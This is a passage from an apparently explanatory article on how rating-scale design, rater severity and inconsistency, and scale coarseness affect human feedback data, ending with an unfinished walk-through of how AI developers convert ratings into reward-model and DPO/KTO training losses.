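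Kaiser and Lepinteur describe this as mildly uneven, which may slightly understate it. For someone with a score of 0.174, a typical gap is about 50% larger or smaller than the average gap. Randomly placed sliders would give a score of about 0.3. Still, many people reported equal or nearly equal steps, and some of the unevenness may reflect how hard the task is.

Unevenness varied from person to person, and people's recorded characteristics explained little of the variation. Average unevenness did not differ significantly between the United States (0.180) and the United Kingdom (0.167), but these countries are culturally similar, so the result provides little evidence about the rest of the world.

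Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing to find out whether uneven steps matter in practice. About 25% of the results could change direction if people's steps were uneven to a plausible degree. If the researchers assumed only that higher numbers meant greater satisfaction, the share rose to about 60%. The relative size of two effects, such as those of income and unemployment, was much less stable than their direction. If AI ratings behave similarly, "system B is better than system A" is a safer conclusion than "B improved twice as much as C".

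### Severe raters and unimpressed ones

Nothing in Tom's ratings shows that he is severe. They would look exactly the same if he used the scale just as Maya does, with a = 3.5 and b = 1, and had lower opinions of the five answers:

| Answer | Tom's opinion if he is severe with a narrow spread | Tom's opinion if he uses the scale like Maya | Felt score either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | −1.8 | 1.7 |
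| 2 | −0.6 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 3.3 |

In the third column, Tom thinks all five answers are below standard and sees less difference between them. Maya's scores are ambiguous too, since their wide range could mean that she uses more of the scale or that she feels more strongly about the answers.

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, because several explanations fit the data equally well. Collecting more ordinary ratings from Tom does not solve it. Giving both raters the same outputs shows that they differ, and random assignment ensures that neither gets worse outputs on average, but neither method shows whether Tom uses the scale differently or dislikes the way chatbots write. Normalisation, which rescales every rater's scores to the same average or spread, treats such differences as effects of the scale. If Tom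 is right that the answers are poor, normalisation removes that opinion from his scores.

Raising all of a rater's cut points by one point also has the same effect as lowering a_i by one. Researchers therefore have to fix some of these numbers by convention before they can estimate the others.

Developers can separate scale use from opinion if they collect other data, such as ratings of something with a known value. In a method that Kaiser and Lepinteur take from Oswald (2008), people rate how tall they are from 0 to 10 and then report their actual height. The average height of the people who choose each number shows how far apart the numbers are.

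AI raters might similarly be asked to rate the length of ten texts from 1 to 5. If Tom's scores are also lower and closer together than Maya's on this task, the way he uses the scale is the more likely explanation, since his tastes should not affect how he rates length. This test only works if people use scales for length and quality in the same way. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite Benjamin and colleagues (2023) to support the idea that scale use is a stable personal trait, but a rater who is lenient when rating length could still be strict when rating medical advice.

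A developer could also ask a question with a natural zero point, such as whether the rater prefers this answer to no answer. If Tom would gladly use four of the answers that he scored 2 or 3, he is a severe rater, but if he would rather do without them, he dislikes them. To measure how strongly raters feel, the developer could ask how much money a better answer is worth to them, as Whitfill and Slocum did, though a dollar matters more to some people than to others.

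Another possible check is to compare ratings with what people do afterwards. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2022 study by Kaiser and Oswald, which found a nearly straight-line relationship between people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health and whether they later quit. A developer could similarly check whether raters go on to use the answers they scored 4.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* ranked the paintings using comparisons, then used those whose ratings showed little disagreement as fixed points for the 1-to-5 scale. Two statistical methods produced nearly the same final scores, differing by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. This procedure gives the experts a common scale, but it cannot show whether they rate harshly as a group.

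Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Someone who always rates emotional support would look perfectly consistent, but a low score from them would reflect a lack of support rather than severity or a poor opinion of the information. To detect such differences, researchers need to interview raters or test whether particular items work differently for different groups.

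Repeated ratings can distinguish a rater who uses a wide range of the scale from one who scores erratically. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater. In their example, repeating 5% of the ratings in a 10,000-rating project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### When a rater's scores do not repeat

In the model so far, each rater has one fixed opinion of each output, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no stable opinion to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to political questions often had little connection with their answers to the same questions months earlier. People without an opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

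Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A rater whose severity, spread and opinion stayed fixed could not have given all three scores. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the rater had no real preference about a greeting. The rater may also have been influenced by context, judging the reply against different alternatives each time.

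It is hard to say how often a rater gives the same reply different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-identical prompts where the same rater had scored the replies. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies, and in 44 of the 65, both replies came from the same model. In the other 71, the rater may have given different scores because the replies were different.

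In an appendix to the paper, the researchers apply the same similarity threshold and 15-point cutoff to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs and find that 54.9% are inconsistent. The estimate ranges from a fifth to more than half, depending on which pairs they include.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same:

| Their explanation for the conflicting scores | Cases | Share of the 44 |
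|---|---|---|
| The rater had no real preference | 25 | 57% |
| The rater formed a preference on the spot | 14 | 32% |
| The rater was confused or careless | 4 | 9% |
| The rater had a real but unsettled view | 1 | 2% |

The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, and left out every case in which a rater gave similar scores twice, so these shares don't estimate how often raters lack a preference. The researchers also had to guess what a rater was thinking when they sorted the cases. They put conflicting scores for a greeting in the first row because they could not think of a reason for anyone to prefer one score to another, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up there.

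Even large differences in how individual raters score similar requests do not necessarily bias the average. In PluriHarms, a second dataset in the study, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Two of the requests were differently worded questions about how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of the raters scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the differences largely cancelled out, and the averages were 48 and 49.

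For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share of raters, 24%, gave scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to the first version and 0 to the second. This time the averages differed, at 80 and 65, because the change in wording shifted scores mostly in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests as equivalent, but some raters may have found the first more worrying because it mentions ignoring alarms. Either way, collecting more ratings would not remove the difference between the averages.

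### Does the top of the scale explain the 13-point gap?

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Inconsistency had a strong negative correlation with average harm rating (−0.65). They conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward permissive judgments.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated:

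inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for a random set of the rater's scores

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. A low ratio means that a rater gives similar scores to prompts about the same kind of harm. But those prompts can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater could have a higher ratio than a careless one.

The limited room at the top of the scale could explain part of the 13-point gap. A rater who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 cannot vary much within that theme. Dividing by the rater's own overall variance partly corrects for this, because a rater who scores close to 100 in every theme also has a low overall variance. The correction helps less if scores cluster near 100 only in the most harmful themes.

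Suppose a lenient rater scores five mild prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five prompts on a harmful theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A severe rater has the same opinions but scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100.

| | Lenient rater | Severe rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the harmful theme | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Variance in the harmful theme | 250 | 20 |
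| Variance of all ten scores | 1,222 | 760 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Average of all ten scores | 50 | 74 |

The severe rater looks far more consistent and gives higher harm ratings, although both raters are equally careful. In a theme containing only the five mild prompts, the lenient rater would look more consistent, with a ratio of 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the severe rater. The overall effect therefore depends on how many themes lie near the top of the scale. At least some probably do, because two PluriHarms prompts about gaining children's trust online had average scores of 86 and 80.

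Neither the paper nor its appendices report a test of this explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues could repeat the analysis using only themes with average scores near 50, where raters have room to score both higher and lower. If the gap remained about as large, the scale's upper limit would not be the main cause.

The answer matters for anyone who wants to remove inconsistent raters. In simulated panels of five people, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 17 prompts. If the ratio partly measures leniency, filtering raters by it would remove people for giving lower scores, so the remaining raters would see more harm.

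## Can a change of scale create or remove a gap between groups?

Raters may score one group's work lower than equally good work by another group, and the scale affects the size of that gap. Two studies, one of university teachers and one of home repair workers, found that such a gap disappeared after an organisation switched to a scale with fewer points. In both, people were rating other people, so the findings may not apply to ratings of AI outputs.

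### A university moves from ten points to six

In *Scaling Down Inequality* (2019), Rivera and Tilcsik studied a North American university that replaced its 10-point teaching evaluation scale with a 6-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, students rated female instructors lower than male instructors on the old scale, but this gap disappeared on the new one. Tilcsik says in *Want to eliminate workplace bias?* (2019) that the size of the effect somewhat surprised the researchers.

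The staff, courses or students may have changed at around the same time as the scale, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. Such a change could have closed the gap only if it affected men's and women's ratings differently, for instance if the lowest-rated women had stopped teaching.

Rivera and Tilcsik also ran a survey experiment that avoids this problem. All the participants read the same lecture text, but the researchers varied at random whether the instructor was a man or a woman and whether the scale had 10 points or 6. With the ratings converted to a common range, the effect of the scale on the gender gap is:

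effect = (men's average − women's average on 10 points) − (men's average − women's average on 6 points)

A positive result means that the 10-point scale favours men more than the 6-point scale does. The experiment reproduced the pattern from the university. The lecture was identical, so a difference in teaching cannot explain the gap. The result also implies that a longer scale could create a gap where a shorter one shows none. But the participants only read a text, and students who attend a whole course have much more to base a rating on.

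Rivera and Tilcsik's explanation is that a perfect 10 suggests brilliance, a quality people credit to men more readily than to women, while a 6 out of 6 does not. A student could think that a man and a woman taught equally well and still feel that only the man deserved a 10. Tilcsik also points out that a six-point scale keeps students from making fine distinctions.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the gap comes from the top score's association with brilliance, a university could keep ten points and describe the top one as "met all the aims of the course". If it comes from fine distinctions, a new label would do little and the university would have to use fewer points. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the label and the number of points independently.

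### A repair platform moves from five stars to thumbs

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Botelho, Jun and colleagues studied a similar change on an unnamed online platform for home services. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that they analysed 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 customer ratings from the United States and Canada. The platform switched abruptly from five stars to thumbs-up or thumbs-down without announcing the change, so customers could not adjust in advance.

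| | White workers | Non-white workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the five-star scale | 4.79 | 4.72 | 0.07 stars |
| Share of ratings with five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% | 3.5 percentage points |
| Share of ratings with a thumbs-up | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.5 percentage points |

Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* gives the averages, and Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* gives the five-star shares. Franklin gives the thumbs-up shares while describing the researchers' experiments, so they may not come from the platform. But they are close to the figure of about 95% that the Institute for Gender and the Economy reports for both groups on the platform.

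The gap was only 0.07 stars, but the platform gave workers with lower average ratings a smaller share of the revenue from their later jobs. The researchers estimated that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. Pay brackets can magnify small differences. If a hypothetical platform paid a higher rate to workers with at least 4.75 stars, someone with 4.79 would qualify and someone with 4.72 would not. Rotman Insights Hub reports no racial difference in earnings for the same job among workers who joined after the switch.

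Botelho and colleagues argue that a five-star scale lets a customer rate a non-white worker slightly lower and still consider the rating good. With only thumbs up or thumbs down, the same customer would have to call good work bad, which few people with a subtle bias would do.

The averages suggest that slight downgrades from five stars to four account for only part of the gap. On a five-star scale, the difference between two groups' averages is the sum of the differences in their shares of ratings with at least two stars, at least three, at least four, and five. The difference at five stars was 3.5 percentage points, which accounts for 0.035 of the 0.07-star gap. If both sets of figures describe the same ratings, the other half must come from differences in the shares with at least two, three, or four stars.

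The field data also cannot establish that the two groups did equally good work. To address this, Botelho and colleagues ran preregistered online experiments in which participants rated equivalent work by workers of different races. They also measured what psychologists call modern racism, which they describe as a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. Participants who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale, but their beliefs affected their ratings less when they used thumbs up or down.

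In another version, participants still used five stars, but the researchers told them to focus only on whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racist beliefs, those who received this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who did not. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery. The result suggests that a platform could get some of the benefit by changing only the instructions.

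According to Rotman Insights Hub, the platform's new system asked customers only whether they would use the contractor again. That is a different question from how many stars a job deserves, so the new wording may have contributed to the effect along with the smaller number of options.

The number of points on the scale does not easily explain both studies' results. Rivera and Tilcsik found no gender gap on a six-point scale, while Botelho and colleagues found a racial gap on a five-point scale. The studies covered different settings and different biases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with the idea that the meaning of the top mark matters as well as the number of marks below it. Five stars, like a 10, may suggest perfection, whereas a thumbs-up only has to mean the work was good.

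*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* acknowledges that it studied only male workers. It also warns that people in online experiments know they are being observed and may hide their views on race, so an experiment can miss effects that appear in real ratings.

### Does a coarser scale remove a bias or hide it?

Raters might still think less of one group's work but have no way to record it. Removing the gap in ratings may be good enough for a worker whose pay depends on them, but the bias could reappear if someone later asks the same raters a more detailed question.

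The experiment with the good-or-bad instruction is some evidence that a two-option scale does more than hide bias. All five stars were still available, and participants with racist beliefs gave more favourable ratings. But they may only have decided that "good" meant five stars, without changing their opinion of the work. Participants also said their biases were less likely to influence them with two options, but this is weak evidence because people are poor judges of biases they may not know they have.

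The platform's figures are also inconclusive. The differences at the three lower cut-offs on the star scale average a little over one percentage point, for a total of about 3.5 points. If customers' opinions had not changed and the thumbs scale had only merged some of the stars, a gap close to that average would have been unsurprising. The reported gap of half a point is smaller, but not by enough to rule out merging.

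The remaining gap also looks different as a ratio. On the five-star scale, non-white workers received less than the top rating about 27% more often than white workers did (16.6% of ratings against 13.1%). On the thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale, they did so about 12% more often (4.6% against 4.1%). The difference on the thumbs scale may be due to chance. If it is real, the change of scale cut the disparity by more than half, and the rest was hard to see because so many ratings were thumbs-up.

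#### Bias at the cut-off

A two-point scale still has one cut-off, and a slight bias can push an answer across it. How often this happens depends on how many answers are close to the cut-off. Suppose raters take 0.3 points off the score they have in mind for every answer in casual English. An answer drops to a lower rating only if its original score cleared a cut-off by less than 0.3. The table shows how many answers drop among 100 from a strong AI system and 100 from a weak one, assuming that raters give a thumbs-up to anything they would rate 3 or higher.

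| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that only just earn a 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Answers that only just earn a 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Answers that only just earn a 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers that only just earn a 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Gap on the five-point scale | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| Gap in thumbs-ups | 1 percentage point | 11 percentage points |

Both systems have the same gap of 0.20 points on the five-point scale. Switching to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings nearly removes the gap for the strong system, whose borderline answers lie mostly between 4 and 5. For the weak system, the switch widens the gap from 5% of the distance between 1 and 5 to 11% of the distance between a thumbs-down and a thumbs-up (11 percentage points).

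The repair platform was more like the strong system, because customers were satisfied with about 95% of jobs. We can therefore learn little from its results about how a thumbs scale would affect ratings where half the work is borderline. The position of the cut-off also matters. If a developer told raters to give a thumbs-up only to excellent answers, the cut-off would be where the strong system's bias is largest.

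#### Lost differences in quality

A coarser scale can also lose real differences. Botelho and colleagues reply that the finer scale was not very precise, because customers do not share a standard for what each star means and may be unable to judge subtle differences in quality. Rice Business adds that 85% of customers already gave five stars.

That points to a ceiling effect, but the other 15% of star ratings may still have contained useful information. Only about 5% of thumbs ratings were negative, so a worker needs many more of them before a weakness becomes visible. If each rating is independent, a worker with a 5% chance of a thumbs-down on every job has a 36% chance of getting none in 20 ratings (0.95^20). A worker with twice that chance of a thumbs-down would still get none 12% of the time. A worker who gets five stars on 85% of jobs has only a 4% chance of 20 five-star ratings in a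 row.

If nearly everyone has a similar rating, a pay system based on ratings will treat nearly everyone alike, even if some do better work. Closing the racial gap in earnings is a benefit, but it does not show that the new ratings measure quality better. To show that, researchers would need to check whether stars or thumbs more accurately predict an independent measure of quality, such as how often a repair had to be redone.

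Botelho and colleagues suggest recovering detail by asking several yes-or-no questions about well-defined criteria. Raters of an AI answer might say whether it is correct, complete, clear, safe and the right length. Counting the yes answers gives a total from 0 to 5, which has as many levels as Rivera and Tilcsik's six-point scale, but each point has a stated meaning. Vague criteria would bring the problem back, since "clear" leaves more room for a dislike of casual English than "correct" does. DeCelles also suggests letting customers leave detailed feedback that does not affect pay, and checking ratings regularly for differences between groups.

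Organisations can also try to change how raters think. Peterson, Biederman and colleagues (2019) tested one such intervention in *Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching*. When Mitchem and colleagues repeated it across a biology department in 2025, it sometimes raised women's scores but often had no effect. Changing the scale may be more dependable, but the evidence comes from one university, one platform and the same researchers' experiments.

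### Would the same happen with AI outputs?

Neither Rivera and Tilcsik nor Botelho and colleagues studied ratings of AI outputs, and whether their findings apply to AI feedback is untested. The obvious experiment would vary both the rating scale and the apparent source of a text. Kern and colleagues showed that the layout of a rating task can change a trained model, but they did not examine whether it changed a gap between groups of writers.

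The groups would also be different, because a rater who judges a chatbot's answer isn't rating a teacher or a plumber. Raters could instead be biased by the answer's dialect, by its variety of English, such as Indian or Nigerian English, or by the belief that a machine wrote it. A gap in the ratings would not always be bias, because some of these features can legitimately affect quality. For example, an answer in casual English is worse if the user asked for a formal letter.

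Developers have more control over paid raters than a platform has over its customers. They can train raters, define every score in writing and replace raters who ignore the definitions. This may leave less ambiguity in the scores and so less room for bias, in which case using fewer points on the scale would reduce a gap between groups less than it did on the repair platform. Users who give a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are more like the platform's customers, since they receive no training and may each have their own idea of what deserves a thumbs-up.

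Plain comparisons need to be tested separately from thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings, even though both offer only two options. A rater can give a thumbs-up to both a formal answer and a casual one. In a comparison without ties, the rater has to pick one, so a slight preference for formal English could decide every pair of equally good answers. Because raters can't record that the preference is slight, plain comparisons could produce the largest gap of any format.

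A direct test could start with answers that give the same information in two varieties of English. Researchers would randomly assign raters to use thumbs up or down, a five-point scale, a ten-point scale or side-by-side comparisons. Except in the comparisons, each rater would see only one version of any answer. The test would need both strong and weak answers, because the effect of the cut-off depends on how many answers are borderline. To test whether raters mark down answers attributed to machines, researchers could change only the label that names the author as a person or an AI system.

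## How do AI developers turn scale answers into a training signal?

Developers often collect more detail from raters than they use in training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic reports that raters chatted with an assistant and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They could also record how strong their preference was. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a scale with eight options, or four strengths in each direction. Anthropic discarded every comparison at the weakest strength and kept only which reply won in the rest, so narrow and overwhelming wins became identical training examples.

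Discarding the weakest preferences wasted less useful data than it might seem, because the middle buttons largely served as a tie option, which the scale lacked. Anthropic had told raters to press a button near the middle if the two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems.

The table lists other scales that developers and researchers have documented. Meta describes its training in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Liu, Pan and colleagues report which preference strengths Meta kept for Llama 3 in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024). Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained models on the slider scores in the PRISM dataset for *PRISM-X* (2026).

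| Project | What raters had to answer | What developers kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Which of two replies is better, with four strengths in each direction | The winner, except at the weakest strength |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | A 1-to-7 quality rating and yes-or-no questions for each output, then a ranking of 4 to 9 outputs | The winner of every pair in the ranking that was not a tie |
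| Llama 2, 2023 | Which of two replies is better, with four strengths from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure" | The winner and the strength |
| Llama 3, 2024 | The same kind of comparison; raters also improved some winning replies by hand | The order of the replies, using only the two highest strengths |
| PRISM, 2024 | A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" for each reply | The preferred reply in each pair (in Kirk and colleagues' 2026 training) |
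| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Five ratings from 1 to 5 for each answer, then a graded comparison with three strengths in each direction | The ratings for some reward models; the winner, with or without the strength, for others |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down from ChatGPT users | An extra reward signal; OpenAI did not publish the formula |

Most of these records describe models that developers have since replaced, and newer systems are harder to document. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how the data was collected. The largest recent public datasets he knows of are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference. Developers also have not made public how they balance human feedback against feedback from other AI systems in their latest models.

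### Keeping only the winner

The simplest conversion reduces a graded comparison to a win. The reward model gives the winner a score r_w and the loser a score r_l, and training adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, so σ(r_w − r_l) is the model's predicted probability that the winning answer beats the losing one. If the model scores the winner 1 point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point lower, the loss rises to 1.31.

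Recording only which response a rater preferred removes differences in how much of the scale raters use, as well as differences in harshness, which cancel out when one rater compares two responses. A rater who says "much better" leaves the same record as one who says "slightly better". Each rater's threshold for calling a tie still affects the training data, because developers usually leave tied pairs out of reward model training.

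A ranking works the same way once developers split it into pairs. If a rater ranks four outputs and ties two of them for second place, there are six pairs. Ouyang and colleagues would have dropped the tied pair and used the other five, even though their interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted (it learned peculiarities of the training examples), so they processed all the pairs for a prompt together and averaged their losses. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

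Developers can also turn ratings into wins, where the higher-rated of two replies beats the other. PRISM's participants placed each reply on the slider without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100. If one person's scores for three replies are 90, 88 and 10, the win of 90 over 88 counts as much as the win of 90 over 10. The rater's severity cancels out because one person gave all the scores, but it would remain if a developer paired one person's 90 with another person's 88. The ceiling effect remains in either case, because two replies rated "Perfect" have no winner and so give the reward model no example of the difference between them.

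Kirk and colleagues did not train a separate reward model on these pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same loss to the language model itself. Each answer's score depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than before training:

score = β × log(probability now / probability before training)

The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. If β is 1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the scores are 0.69 and −0.69, the gap between them is 1.39, and the loss is 0.22. Training without a reward model keeps the same features of the scale, because the input is still a list of which answers won.

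### Adding a margin for strength

Meta wanted the Llama 2 reward model to learn larger gaps for stronger preferences. It subtracted a margin m from the gap before calculating the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

In the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta tried, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 with no margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two scores for a strong preference long after it has nearly stopped doing so for a weak one.

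The raters' answers give an order of strengths, and the developer chooses how large a margin to assign to each. Meta's smaller set of margins used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the same four labels, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a version of the formula with an extra coefficient that scales all the margins. Both of Meta's sets also treat the steps between neighbouring labels as equal, an assumption that is just as easy to make with a 1-to-5 rating.

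A margin also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and all 100 call the difference slight. Without a margin, the total loss is lowest when A scores 1.10 points higher than B, which corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.78 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to 86%. If all the raters had said "significantly better", with a margin of 3, the loss would be lowest at 3.70 points, or 98%, although a quarter of them still preferred B. So a developer who trains with margins should not treat the score gaps as predictions of how many people will prefer each answer.

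With margins, differences in raters' severity still cancel out, but differences in how widely they use the scale matter again. Maya and Tom, the two imaginary raters with identical opinions, might compare the same two answers, and Maya might call one "much better" where Tom calls it "better". Her judgment would then have a margin of 3 and his a margin of 2, so hers would push the answers' scores further apart. Margins work as intended only if "slightly better" means the same to every rater, or if differences between raters average out within every kind of prompt. The next section covers how much extra influence this gives raters like Maya.

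Wang and colleagues tried another way to use strength. They multiplied the ordinary loss by m:

loss = −m × log σ(r_w − r_l)

Multiplying the loss on a "much better" pair by three has the same effect as including that pair three times in the training data. At a gap of 1 point, the loss is 0.31 for "slightly better" and 0.94 for "much better". Unlike a margin, the multiplier does not increase the best gap when all raters choose the same strength. In the example with 75 and 25 raters, the best gap would stay at 1.10 points whether everyone said "slightly" or "much". Differences in how raters use the scale still affect training, because a rater who says "much better" more freely creates more of the heavily weighted examples.

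Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. Meta had found that it made the Llama 2 reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different replies, but reports that the improvements shrank as the amount of data grew. It then used strength ratings only to choose which pairs to keep. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta merged "significantly better" with "better" and discarded the two weaker levels. A rater who rarely goes beyond "slightly better" would contribute little to such a dataset, so leaving strength out of the training formula does not fully remove the effect of differences in how widely raters spread their answers.

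### Predicting the rating itself

If raters score answers one at a time, a reward model can learn to predict the score. The usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r − y)²

The loss is the square of the difference between the model's prediction, r, and the rating, y. If the model predicts 4 and the rater gives a 5, the loss is 1. If the rater gives a 2, the error is twice as large, so the loss is 4. When several ratings of one answer differ, the prediction with the smallest total loss is their average.

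This approach, called regression, keeps both severity and spread. They matter most when different raters score different answers. In the earlier example, Maya gave answer 3 a rating of 4 and Tom gave answer 5 a rating of 3, although both thought answer 5 was better. A reward model trained on only those two ratings would learn the wrong order. If both raters had scored both answers, the averages would be 3.5 for answer 3 and 4 for answer 5, which is the right order.

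The scale's upper limit also affects the reward model. Suppose two answers both receive a 5, the top rating, but one is clearly better and the reward model gives it 5.6. The squared-error loss of 0.36 pulls that score back toward 5, so training discourages the model from making a correct distinction. Comparisons have no such limit, since raters can always prefer a new answer to the current best one.

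A clear advantage of regression is that a predicted rating describes the quality of a single answer. A predicted rating of 2 out of 5 suggests a poor answer, whereas an answer that wins a comparison may only be the better of two bad ones. Raters of Meta's safety data gave each pair a separate safety label, and *Llama 2* reports that both replies were unsafe in 35% of pairs. To deal with this problem, Wang and colleagues gave raters a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", and left those judgments out.

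Ouyang and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem, because training on comparisons left their reward model's scores with no natural zero. Before the final stage of training, they chose a reference point by shifting all the scores so that answers written by their contractors scored 0 on average.

### Treating weak preferences as probabilities

The ordinary win loss treats every preference as certain. Once a rater has called A slightly better, training rewards an ever larger gap in A's favour. Soft labels avoid this by recording the judgment as a number z between 0 and 1:

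loss = −z × log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − z) × log σ(r_B − r_A)

A clear win for A has z = 1, which gives the ordinary loss, and a clear win for B has z = 0. Liu and colleagues use 0.5 for a tie and suggest 0.75 for "A is slightly better". The table compares the losses for one "slightly better" judgment as the gap between the scores grows.

| A's lead over B | Winner only | Margin of 1 | Soft label of 0.75 |
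|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a lead of 1.10 points and rises if the lead grows further. A margin widens the gap for strong preferences, while a soft label limits it for weak ones. Soft labels also make ties useful, because training on a tie brings the reward model's two scores closer together.

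Soft labels cancel out a rater's severity, as any comparison does, but they still reflect the rater's spread, meaning how readily the rater chooses answers far from the middle of the scale. If Maya says "better" where Tom says "slightly better", her label is 1 and his is 0.75. Training on her label pushes the gap between the two responses' scores upward without limit, while training on his stops pushing it upward at 1.10.

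It seems right to treat weak preferences as less certain. On Meta's helpfulness test, where guessing would score 50%, its helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices that raters had marked "significantly better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better". *Llama 2* also reports that raters agreed with each other more often when the replies were more distinct. But the accuracy figures do not establish that 0.75 is the right number for "slightly better", because accuracy depends on the reward model's own mistakes as well as on the raters' uncertainty.

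Liu and colleagues justify their numbers by assuming that z, averaged over all raters, should equal the share of the population that prefers A, and that changing the number of options should not alter that average. They compare this with a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

The assumption can hold on scales of any length. If 80% of people prefer A, a scale with a tie option gives the right average when 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose a tie (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). But it can also easily fail. Suppose the 20% who prefer B feel strongly and all choose B, while half of those who prefer A think the difference is small and choose a tie. The average is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, so adding the tie option has lowered A's apparent support from 80% to 60% without changing anyone's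 preference.

A developer might welcome that change because it reflects how strongly people feel, but the number is no longer the share of people who prefer A. The ox is also an easy case for averaging, since everyone guessed in pounds and no guess hit the end of a scale. The survey experiments described earlier found that changing the numbers or labels on a scale can shift a whole group's average answer, which is the sort of bias that the assumption rules out.

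Liu and colleagues propose defining the labels in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This should lead raters to use the label more consistently with one another. It would also have them predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, so a rater who dislikes flattery but expects most people to enjoy it would have to mark the flattering answer as better.

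### Training on single thumbs

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply rates a single answer, so there is no losing answer whose score can be subtracted. Lambert mentions an algorithm for this kind of data, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

Like DPO, KTO trains the language model directly. It starts from s, the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write the answer than before training. It then compares s with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved on answers in general. (This z is unrelated to the soft labels above.) The two ends of the scale have separate losses:

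loss for a thumbs-up = w_up × (1 − σ(β(s − z)))

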